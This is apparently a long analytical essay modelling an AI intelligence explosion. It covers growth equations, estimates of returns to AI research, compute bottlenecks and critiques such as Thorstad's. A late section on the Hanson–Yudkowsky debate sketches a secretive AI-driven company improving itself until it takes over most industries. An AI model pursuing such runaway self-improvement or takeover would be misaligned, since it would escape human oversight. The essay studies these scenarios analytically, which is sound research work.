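Suppose the first machine needs four years to design its successor. If every machine is twice as able as its designer and therefore works twice as fast, the generations take 4, 2, 1 and ½ years and so on. Infinitely many generations fit into eight years, twice the length of the first, so ability follows a hyperbola that rises without limit as the eighth year ends. Smaller gains only postpone this date. If every machine is 10% more able and 10% faster than its designer, infinitely many generations fit into 44 years.

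The outcome changes if each machine gains a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. Suppose successive machines have abilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and each works at a speed proportional to its ability. The generations then take 4, 2, 1⅓ and 1 years. They keep getting shorter, but their total length has no limit. Ability reaches 10 after 11 years, 100 after 21 and 1,000 after 30. Each tenfold increase takes about nine years, so ability follows ordinary exponential growth.

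Ability levels off if each gain is half the one before, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Faster design doesn't prevent this, because no machine is ever more than about 21% faster than the first, so each design still takes more than three years. The fixed-step machines' percentage gains also shrink (100%, 50%, 33%, 25%), but slowly enough that ability keeps rising without limit.

These examples assume that every design takes the same amount of work. Later designs may well be harder. Suppose that ability and speed still double each time, but the work grows too:

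| Work for each design, compared with the one before | Successive generations (years) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 ... | Infinity after 8 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 4, 3, 2.25, 1.7 ... | Infinity after 16 years |
| Twice as much | 4, 4, 4, 4 ... | Exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 4, 6, 9, 13.5 ... | Growth slower than exponential, but without limit |

Ability runs away only if it rises faster than the difficulty of the next design.

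### A rule with one exponent

Research doesn't really come in tidy generations, so most models treat growth as continuous. Sandberg discusses a rule that covers the main cases:

dX/dt = gX^φ

X is the growing quantity, such as ability or knowledge, g sets the pace, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly X feeds its own growth. When X doubles, the yearly gain becomes 2^φ times as large. Growth is linear if φ is 0 and exponential if φ is 1. If φ is above 1, the percentage growth rate itself rises. Starting from X = 1, the solution is then

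X = (1 − (φ − 1)gt)^(−1/(φ − 1))

The bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/((φ − 1)g), and X becomes infinite. If φ is below 1, the same formula holds, but the bracket grows, and X rises only as a power of time.

The table uses Solomonoff's human pace, a doubling every four years, as the starting growth rate in every row.

| φ | Years until X has grown 1,000 times | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|
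| 0 | 5,765 | never |
| 0.5 | 353 | never |
| 1 | 39.9 | never |
| 1.01 | 38.5 | 577 |
| 1.1 | 28.8 | 57.7 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Hans Moravec worked through this rule and was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough for a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he points out that the singularity moves further into the future as the exponent falls towards 1, but "never actually goes away" until the exponent reaches 1.

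The line at φ = 1 is mathematically sharp, but in practice how far φ is above 1 matters more than whether it is above 1 at all. Exponents of 1 and 1.01 give a thousandfold increase within about 16 months of each other. The curve for 1.01 then takes more than five centuries to reach infinity. Halfway there, X would already have grown by a factor of about 10^30, so something would surely have interfered.

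Some economists have used the rule to argue that knowledge must grow exponentially. They rule out any φ above 1 because knowledge would become infinite at a finite date, and any φ below 1 because it would have started from zero at a finite date in the past. Sandberg objects that a simplified model needn't hold for all time. That seems right, because the argument shows only that no exponent other than 1 can hold forever, and a few decades with φ above 1 would be enough for a loop to change the world.

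### Moravec's models and Kurzweil's doubt

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), W stands for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. Moravec first assumed that V = exp(W), so that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. He was thinking of independent inventions. One might halve the computation a task needs, another might double the computation done by the same number of circuits, and a third might fit twice as many circuits into the same space. Together they would make the computer eight times as fast.

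He then tried different assumptions about who produces the knowledge. If a constant number of humans add to W at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). If computers do all the work, at a rate proportional to their speed, V = −1/t, a hyperbola that reaches infinity at t = 0. Moravec considered it most realistic to add the two together:

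dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

Long before t = 0, this curve is almost exactly exponential because humans do nearly all the work. The model is close to Solomonoff's, since the percentage growth of computer speed is proportional to the combined effort of humans and machines. But it has no budget; existing computers contribute more as they get faster.

Moravec thought V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching through more knowledge takes more computation. He weakened the assumption step by step. The model still produced a singularity with V = exp(√W), and even with the fourth root of W in place of the square root. When speed was only proportional to knowledge (V = W), growth was exponential and there was no singularity. With V = W², there was one again. He pictured this case as a world in which knowledge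 raises both the power of each computer and, in the same proportion, the number of computers. The solution is W = tan(t), the same function that appears in Solomonoff's model when the budget is large, because both equations add a constant to a square.

In 2003 he looked for the exact border between growth that stays finite and growth that becomes infinite at a finite time. In the equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), the growth rate rises slightly faster than in proportion to x. The solution is exp(exp(t) − 1), which is about 600 at t = 2 and about 194 million at t = 3, but is finite at every date. If the bracket is squared, the solution becomes exp(t/(1 − t)), which is infinite at t = 1. Growth can therefore be much faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. A singularity also doesn't need an exponent above 1 on x, since a squared logarithm is enough.

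In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Ray Kurzweil found it hard to justify in theory a rate of growth equal to the size of knowledge "raised to a power greater than 1". He could justify an exponent of 1 with an extra logarithmic factor, and gave the internet as an example. Its value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value grows as n log n, not n². Moravec calculated that an extra factor of this kind gives double-exponential growth with no singularity.

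Kurzweil's example shows that some networks have modest returns, but two ordinary effects can together produce an exponent of 2. If each researcher raises the level of technology, X, at the same percentage rate, a fixed number of researchers produces exponential growth. If the number of researchers is also proportional to X, then dX/dt is proportional to X², although neither assumption includes an exponent above 1. Kurzweil's own model avoids a singularity only because it assumes that resources for computing grow exponentially at a fixed rate, regardless of knowledge. Sandberg sees no clear reason for this assumption and notes that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would bring the singularity back.

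### Solomonoff's equations when research gets harder

Solomonoff's infinity comes from just such a combination. His budget equation (dc/dt = Rx) turns cheaper computing into more researchers, and his research equation (d(ln x)/dt = Ac) turns more researchers into cheaper computing. Two exponents relax the research equation's assumptions that twice as many researchers make twice the progress and that no doubling is harder than the last:

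d(ln x)/dt = A · c^λ · x^(−β)

λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress goes with more researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the community doubles the pace, and if λ is ½, doubling it raises the pace by only 41%, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 1, each doubling of computing power per dollar takes a community of fixed size twice as long as the one before. Solomonoff's paper is the case λ = 1, β = 0.

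To find out when the infinity survives, suppose that it does. Let s be the time left, and suppose that near the end c = C/s^p and x = D/s^q, where C, D, p and q are positive constants. The budget equation becomes

pC/s^(p+1) = RD/s^q

The two sides can match at every moment only if the powers of s are equal, so q = p + 1. In the research equation, the percentage growth rate of x is q/s, so

q/s = A · C^λ · D^(−β) / s^(λp − βq)

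and therefore λp − βq = 1. Putting p + 1 in place of q gives

p = (1 + β)/(λ − β)

The community grows to infinity only if p is positive, which requires λ to be greater than β. This means the returns to research, r = λ/β, must be above 1. Solomonoff's values give p = 1 and q = 2, as in his original model.

If β is greater than λ, no such solution exists. The community instead grows as a power of the time elapsed, t^((1 + β)/(β − λ)), which is slower than exponential. If the exponents are equal, growth is exponential in the long run. With λ = β = 1 and Solomonoff's budget of R = 0.1, the community eventually doubles about every 5.3 years.

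These results also fit the one-exponent rule. Dividing the research equation by the budget equation shows that x grows as c^((1 + λ)/(1 + β)) once the community is large. The rule then applies with φ = (1 + λ)/(1 + β), which is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

Solving the equations numerically for λ = 1 and R = 0.1 gives the following times:

| β | r | Years until the community has grown 100 times | Years until infinity |
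|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 29 | 71 |
| 1 | 1 | 36 | never |
| 2 | 0.5 | 81 | never |

Solomonoff relied only on the community growing hundredfold, and the time this takes does not change sharply as r passes 1. Lowering r from 1.25 to 1 removes the infinity point but delays hundredfold growth by only seven years. However, his forecast of hundredfold growth in 11 years holds only if β is close to zero.

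### What happened to Moore's law

β wasn't zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If progress had never become harder, the original number would have been enough.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of r. When technology improves at a constant rate, the growth in researchers must exactly offset the growth in difficulty, and r then equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The 18-fold rise in research effort is slightly more than four doublings. Transistor numbers doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, which adds up to about 21 doublings. So r is about 5, and β is about 0.2 if λ is 1.

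Solomonoff's assumption was therefore wrong, but his conclusion changes little. With β at 0.2, the infinity point comes after 14.6 years instead of 11. Research became harder, but each doubling of research effort still produced about five doublings in the number of transistors on a chip.

However, the data determine only the ratio of the two exponents. The values λ = ½ and β = 0.1 would fit the same history, and with them the infinity point comes after about 23 years. The estimate also concerns transistors per chip, whereas Solomonoff's x is computing power per dollar.

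*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gets a quite different result when it applies the same research equation to the whole economy's total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. It sets λ to ¾ and β to 2.4, which makes r about 0.31. If the number of researchers depended only on progress in total factor productivity, growth would slow down.

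Even so, they arrive at enormous growth by assuming that the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade once AI does as much research as people. Productivity then rises about fiftyfold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. Here AI gets better and more plentiful for reasons outside the loop. A loop with r below 1 can't keep accelerating by itself, but progress can still be very fast while something else supplies the researchers.

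### Returns to research on AI software

Recent estimates mostly concern a loop that needs no new chips. Better algorithms let the same computers run more or better AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. If the amount of research is proportional to the efficiency of the software, the research equation becomes

d(ln x)/dt = A · x^(λ − β)

where x is now software efficiency. The loop accelerates if λ exceeds β, the same condition as before. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle". Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

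There are reasons to think β is above zero. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that researchers can find each idea only once and have already made some of the easy gains. For example, they have removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

To measure r, we again divide the growth of technology by the growth of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency by how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level. Matching GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took about 700 times less training computation in 2026 than it had seven years earlier, so efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

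Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year when the whole process of building a model is included. They also report that total staff at the leading companies grew two to three times a year. Taking staff as the only measure of research effort gives these values of r:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
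|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times (leading models) | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3 times | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 10 times (the whole process) | 3.32 | 2.10 |

So published figures can support either foom or fizzle. Staff numbers are also a poor measure of research effort, because they include people who do no research and leave out the computers that run experiments. The number of chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If that growth is a better guide to research effort, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of only 0.92. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI systems as researchers, which is the loop's most important input.

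The most widely used estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, with separate estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward) and language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the central values as between 1.2 and 1.9. But Ho and Whitfill stress that their ranges include values above and below 1, and that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. As their title suggests, they think experiments would settle more than further analysis of the historical record.

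Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from historical evidence on the returns to software research. They lowered the returns to account for a shortage of computing for experiments, and raised them because AI researchers would become cleverer as well as more numerous. They estimated a chance of about 60% that software progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, once AI had taken over the research and the initial jump in speed had passed. The research group Forethought, which published the work, concludes from the simulations that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and might be more than ten times as fast. It considers thirty times out of reach without a major new approach, and warns against trusting the exact numbers.

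Chan and colleagues, whose paper appeared in September 2026, are more definite about speed. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Their calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, so it adds no new evidence about r. The value of r determines whether the loop accelerates, but how soon it reaches the tenfold pace also depends on λ and the starting pace. If efficiency is tripling every year when the loop starts and λ is 1, the tenfold pace arrives after 1.7 years for r = 1.9 and after 4.9 years for r = 1.2. If λ is ½, both times double.

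All these estimates also assume that the returns to human research apply to research by machines. AI systems might duplicate one another's work more than people do, especially if they are copies of one model, or they might coordinate better. The estimates also describe research that AI has taken over completely. Before that point, r alone doesn't determine whether the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues multiply it by how much research effort rises with AI capability and by how much capability rises with efficiency. They find that this product is still too small for the loop to sustain itself, though it seems to be growing.

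A measured r needn't stay constant, either. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a while and then fails. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one by a factor of a thousand but can't improve the other, the total falls only by about half, and further progress depends on improving the second process. Some methods also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

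The software estimates hold the amount of hardware fixed, and Solomonoff's loop runs through the price of hardware, but both loops could operate at once. Sandberg describes an economic model in which past inventions and accumulated capital together produce a singularity, although neither could alone. A software r slightly below 1 would therefore not rule out a runaway, though any part of the loop that depended on new chips would be limited by how fast factories could produce them.

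### The curve that reached infinity last month

World population is a rare case in which people have been able to watch a measured loop approach its predicted singularity. Von Foerster's 1960 curve, which became infinite on 13 November 2026, came from an equation of the same form as the one-exponent rule. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes it as dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k), with a best-fitting k of about 1, so the exponent φ was about 2. The 1960 estimate had a margin of error of about 1%, and the curve differed from the population estimates it was based on by about 7% on average.

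Von Foerster's explanation was that people communicate. Animals that can't cooperate mostly compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can form coalitions against nature, and larger coalitions might do better. Michael Kremer's model, in which more people have more ideas and the extra output feeds still more people, gives a more definite mechanism. In Sandberg's summary, Kremer assumed that income per person stays at the level of bare subsistence and that

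dA/dt = BLA

where A is technology, L is population and B is a constant. This is Solomonoff's research equation with people in place of computer scientists, and it likewise corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. The result is a population that grows in proportion to L². Kremer tested the prediction and found that the growth rate had indeed been roughly proportional to population for much of history.

The 1960 formula and the actual population, in billions, compare as follows:

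| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Willms notes that population was still above the formula's curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It dropped below the curve at about that time, which fits the 1993 date that the historian in Gibbs's article gave.

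The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. Shendruk notes that it peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, whereas in hyperbolic growth it keeps rising. Population grew by about 22% in the 1960s, compared with 17% under the formula, and by about 20% in the 1980s, compared with 27%. This helps to explain why Sandberg dates the break to about 1970. Growth stopped following the formula in the 1970s, but the total stayed above the curve for about another two decades because it had started above it, so anyone who checked only the total would have missed the failure during that time.

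The 1960 paper recommended a "people-stat", a social control on births that would bring the average family down to slightly more than two children. The world average has since fallen to about that level without any worldwide control. A later model that Sandberg describes keeps growth proportional to the square of population but accounts for how fast people can reproduce. This removes the singularity and puts the turning point around 2000.

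In Kremer's terms, the link between output and population broke. People became richer and had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. The loop would have failed even if each person had kept adding to technology as before. The corresponding link in Solomonoff's model is the budget equation. His community grows only while somebody keeps paying for more machines, however high the returns to research are.

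## What could stop the loop?

In Solomonoff's equations, cheaper computing goes on sale as soon as the research succeeds. In reality, somebody first has to test the new design, build a factory and deliver the machines. If these steps take a fixed time, however short, the infinity point disappears, even if returns to research are high and funding continues.

### Waiting for the machines

Call the delay τ (tau). The budget equation stays the same, and the research equation becomes

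d(ln x)/dt = A · c(t − τ)

where c(t − τ) is the size of the community τ years earlier. During the first τ years, the right-hand side depends only on the community before the start, which was 1, so x and c are both finite when that period ends. During the next τ years it depends on the community in the first period, which was finite. A finite rate over a finite time gives a finite total, so x and c are finite at the end of this period too. The same reasoning covers every later period, and nothing becomes infinite at any date.

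Growth still accelerates. With Solomonoff's budget of R = 0.1, the equations give these times in years:

| Delay | Until the community has grown 100 times | Until it has grown a million times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| 1 year | 12.9 | 14.0 |
| 4 years | 16.7 | 19.9 |

The delay therefore refutes the infinity point but only postpones the hundredfold growth that Solomonoff relied on.

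The delay may also shrink. In a loop that runs through software, the main delays come from running experiments and training each new system. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that AI could speed up both. If the delay halves with every generation, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time again. Some physical step will presumably set a minimum delay eventually, and any minimum rules out infinity. But a minimum of one day would hardly change Solomonoff's curve until the community had grown several thousandfold.

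### Researchers without computers

A shortage of computing power is a more serious threat to a software-only explosion. AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. Once a company has enough AI researchers to make the best possible use of its chips, more researchers add nothing, and each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. Progress would then slow, no matter how clever the researchers were.

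How soon this happens depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Imagine a laboratory with 100 researchers that can run 100 experiments a month. If every advance takes one experiment and a month of one researcher's time, hiring 900 more researchers produces no extra advances. But if a researcher can also make an advance through ten months of thought alone, the extra 900 add 90 advances a month.

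Economists describe the cases in between with a formula for the speed of progress:

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is research labour, and both start at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits progress. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes as labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

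| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | no limit |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, and argued that with a similar value a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes this. The factory estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess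 that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best, which is already above the 5.7-fold ceiling.

The formula also leads to absurd results in the other direction. With the same ρ and equal weights, it implies that giving unlimited modern computers to a laboratory whose only computer is an abacus would speed up its AI research at most 5.7 times. A constant ρ of −0.4 may hold for small changes in a factory, but it can't hold over that range.

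Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. In that range, computing power would matter little early in an explosion but a great deal later. A sceptic could still argue that even perfect researchers would make today's work only a few times faster, and Forethought admits that this position deserves more study.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and researchers can replace each other at AI companies. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a stronger shift from staff to computing in response would imply that the two are easier to substitute. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they found that the two were good substitutes (a ρ of about 0.6). They then assumed that research needs experiments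 nearly as large as the company's biggest models, which become more expensive as the models grow. On that assumption, they estimated from the same data that researchers and experiments were almost perfect complements, so extra researchers would add practically nothing.

They don't claim to know which version is right, and the data are weak. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. A different ratio wouldn't matter as long as it was constant, but nobody has shown that it was. Forethought also objects to the pessimistic version. Over the past decade, the biggest models have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier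 experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving.

Even without a hard ceiling, a shortage of computing power can stop the loop. If ρ is 0 and computing makes up two-thirds of research input, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%. The returns to research, r, must then be above 3 for growth to run away, but the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Forethought points out, however, that an algorithm twice as efficient also lets a company run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability with the same computing power. If these smaller experiments are good enough, both inputs grow together and the threshold returns to 1.

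Much of the dispute in 2026 has therefore been about whether small experiments are good enough. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson says a key question is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Some important improvements don't show their value at small scale. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing.

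They also suggest a reason for doubt. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected computing power to keep growing, and might find other kinds if it stopped. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that earlier analyses ignored innovations that depend on scale, and that accounting for them makes an explosion less likely. It adds that some analyses also underestimated the pace of software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely.

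Human labour can be a bottleneck too. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research as many tasks that must all be done. If AI becomes cheaper to run but can't do more kinds of task, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. If it can do more kinds of task but gets no cheaper, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. An explosion needs fast enough progress in both. Tadepalli estimates the return on the range of tasks at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, with wide margins of error on both.

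| Source | Estimate | Treatment of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Returns to research fall about threefold, to below 1 | Two-thirds of research input |
| Forethought (May 2025) | 10–40% chance that software alone multiplies effective training compute by 100,000 within a year | ρ probably between −0.2 and 0 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | About 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one year, about 20% of more than ten | Returns lowered for a shortage of experiments |
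| Tadepalli (October 2026) | Explosion in 49% of simulations | Leaves out experiments and training |

The percentages in the table refer to different events, so they can't be averaged. The last one should probably be lower once experiments are included.

The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had recently been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no bottleneck yet that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A twofold speed-up also fits nearly every row of the table for ρ, so we can't infer from it whether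 the loop will soon meet a ceiling.

A loop can speed up research but still be too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for the loop to sustain itself, one extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9%, based on a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's engineers, which was probably exaggerated. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger.

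### When computing stops getting cheaper

The price of computing can't fall forever. Once x reaches a maximum, the research community grows only linearly, by R times that maximum each year. How much this matters depends on how high the maximum is. With R = 0.1, and measuring in human communities:

| Maximum of x | Community when x reaches it | Growth per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 10 |
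| 10,000 | 107 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,074 | 100,000 |

Linear growth can still be extremely fast at first. In the last row, the first doubling after the limit takes four days and the next takes eight.

Thorstad argues that hardware is already near its limits. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and the smallest transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. Shrinking them to one atom wide would fit at most a hundred times as many on a flat chip. Transistors also produce heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But x measures computing per dollar, so cheaper manufacturing or designs better suited to AI could keep raising it after transistors stopped shrinking.

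Ord distinguishes several limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the greatest intelligence that the same computing power could support. The resources of the solar system, which has one of the galaxy's some 200 billion stars, set a further limit. The last is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner wouldn't know everything. An explosion could stop at any of these, so two explosions could end at different levels.

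Nobody knows how far software improvements alone could go. One estimate discussed on the Forethought podcast implies an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's, learning for a million years, but James Tillman, one of the speakers, doubts it.

AI might also design a system that nobody has the hardware to run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as a separate limit, since a shortage of chips or electricity can restrict what AI people can run without weakening the loop that designs it. In its example, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as human-level AI, and the supply grows by about 28% a year. Reaching that level takes about 18 years if the supply starts at just enough for human-level AI, and about ten if it starts at eight times that amount.

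People can also deliberately limit the supply. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad's main objection is that sustained accelerating growth in intelligence is so unlikely at the outset that its proponents would need very strong evidence to make it credible. He cites bottlenecks and physical limits, and he argues that discoveries get harder to make, as fishing in a pond gets harder once the easy fish are caught. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it, since exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and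 protein folding.

He then argues that the hypothesis's best-known defenders haven't met this burden. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence that growth would last. Chalmers also equates intelligence with design ability, though some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

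Thorstad also criticizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* calculates the speed of AI progress by dividing the effort going into improving AI by the difficulty of improving it. In Bostrom's fast scenario, a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort and faces half the difficulty, so progress is four times as fast. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. Bostrom supported the assumption of falling difficulty by citing the history of computing. Capacity had doubled every 18 months, and he supposed that effort had stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort had risen eighteenfold and that computing capacity isn't the same as intelligence.

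There seems to be no full published reply to Thorstad's article, but later work bears on several of his points. Models of a software explosion now routinely include the assumption that ideas get harder to find, and they still produce runaway growth if research effort rises fast enough to compensate. The eighteenfold rise Thorstad cites is the same figure that gives an r of about 5 for computer chips. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas therefore does not refute the hypothesis by itself.

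Thorstad's argument from performance depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The argument also doesn't apply to Solomonoff's model, which requires only that more hardware can run more copies of the same machine. Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022 merely because they had 33 million times as many transistors, but the model doesn't require this.

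Thorstad has a stronger case when he asks for evidence that growth will last. The estimates of r come from a limited range of past progress, and none shows that r would stay above 1 while AI improved by several more orders of magnitude. His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom still seems right. But his advice to give the hypothesis little credence is harder to defend now that explicit models that include diminishing returns produce an explosion in roughly half of their simulations.

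### Faster minds and better minds

Thorstad's objections concern intelligence, but a speed explosion does not require intelligence to change. Suppose everything in Hutter's simulated world ran a thousand times faster. The inhabitants might notice nothing until they looked outside, where everything would seem to have slowed down. If they ordered a chip that took three months to make in the outside world, they would wait 250 years by their own clocks.

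An outside observer would see a year's worth of research arrive in under nine hours, but would find it hard to tell whether the minds inside had become faster or more intelligent. The observer would need to find a result that the original minds couldn't have reached in any amount of time, and might not be able to recognise one. The inhabitants could notice an increase in intelligence more easily, because they could compare the problems they solve now with those they couldn't solve before. If the extra computing power went into copies instead, as it mostly does in Solomonoff's model, they would notice only that there were more of them.

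Speed and intelligence would also meet different obstacles. If minds only became faster, they would still have to wait for chips to be made and experiments to run, and these waits would grow longer relative to their thinking speed. More intelligent minds might find ways to need fewer chips or experiments.

### One system or a whole economy?

If none of these obstacles stops the loop, it could run either in one system or across an entire economy. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

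Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools that help to improve one another and keeps the improvements secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson attributed this to most tools needing thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do better.

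Hanson also listed conditions that keep competitors close together, such as leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products. Yudkowsky agreed that these mattered but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. Engelbart's mouse didn't improve the brains that would design the next device, whereas an AI could improve the system doing the designing. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure what recursivity meant, and that he didn't see why AIs should gain more from early success than human teams with good tools.

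Solomonoff's equations look more like Hanson's picture. They describe one research community and one price of computing, which each discovery lowers for every buyer, and they have no terms for a leader, secrets or rivals.

But the same equations can describe a single secretive company. If it starts with a hundredth of the human research community and spends the whole budget of R = 0.1 itself, but can't use anybody else's discoveries, it reaches infinity after 16.8 years, compared with 11 for the full community. The difference is small because the company soon buys far more machine researchers than it had human ones. Solomonoff's suggestion that expertise works better combined in one mind than spread across a group of experts would favour concentration even more. But the calculation assumes that the company's machines can supply every insight they need, including the thousands of small ones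 that Hanson thought Engelbart's team could have got only from outside.

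## How do the predictions of 1965 and 1985 compare with what happened?

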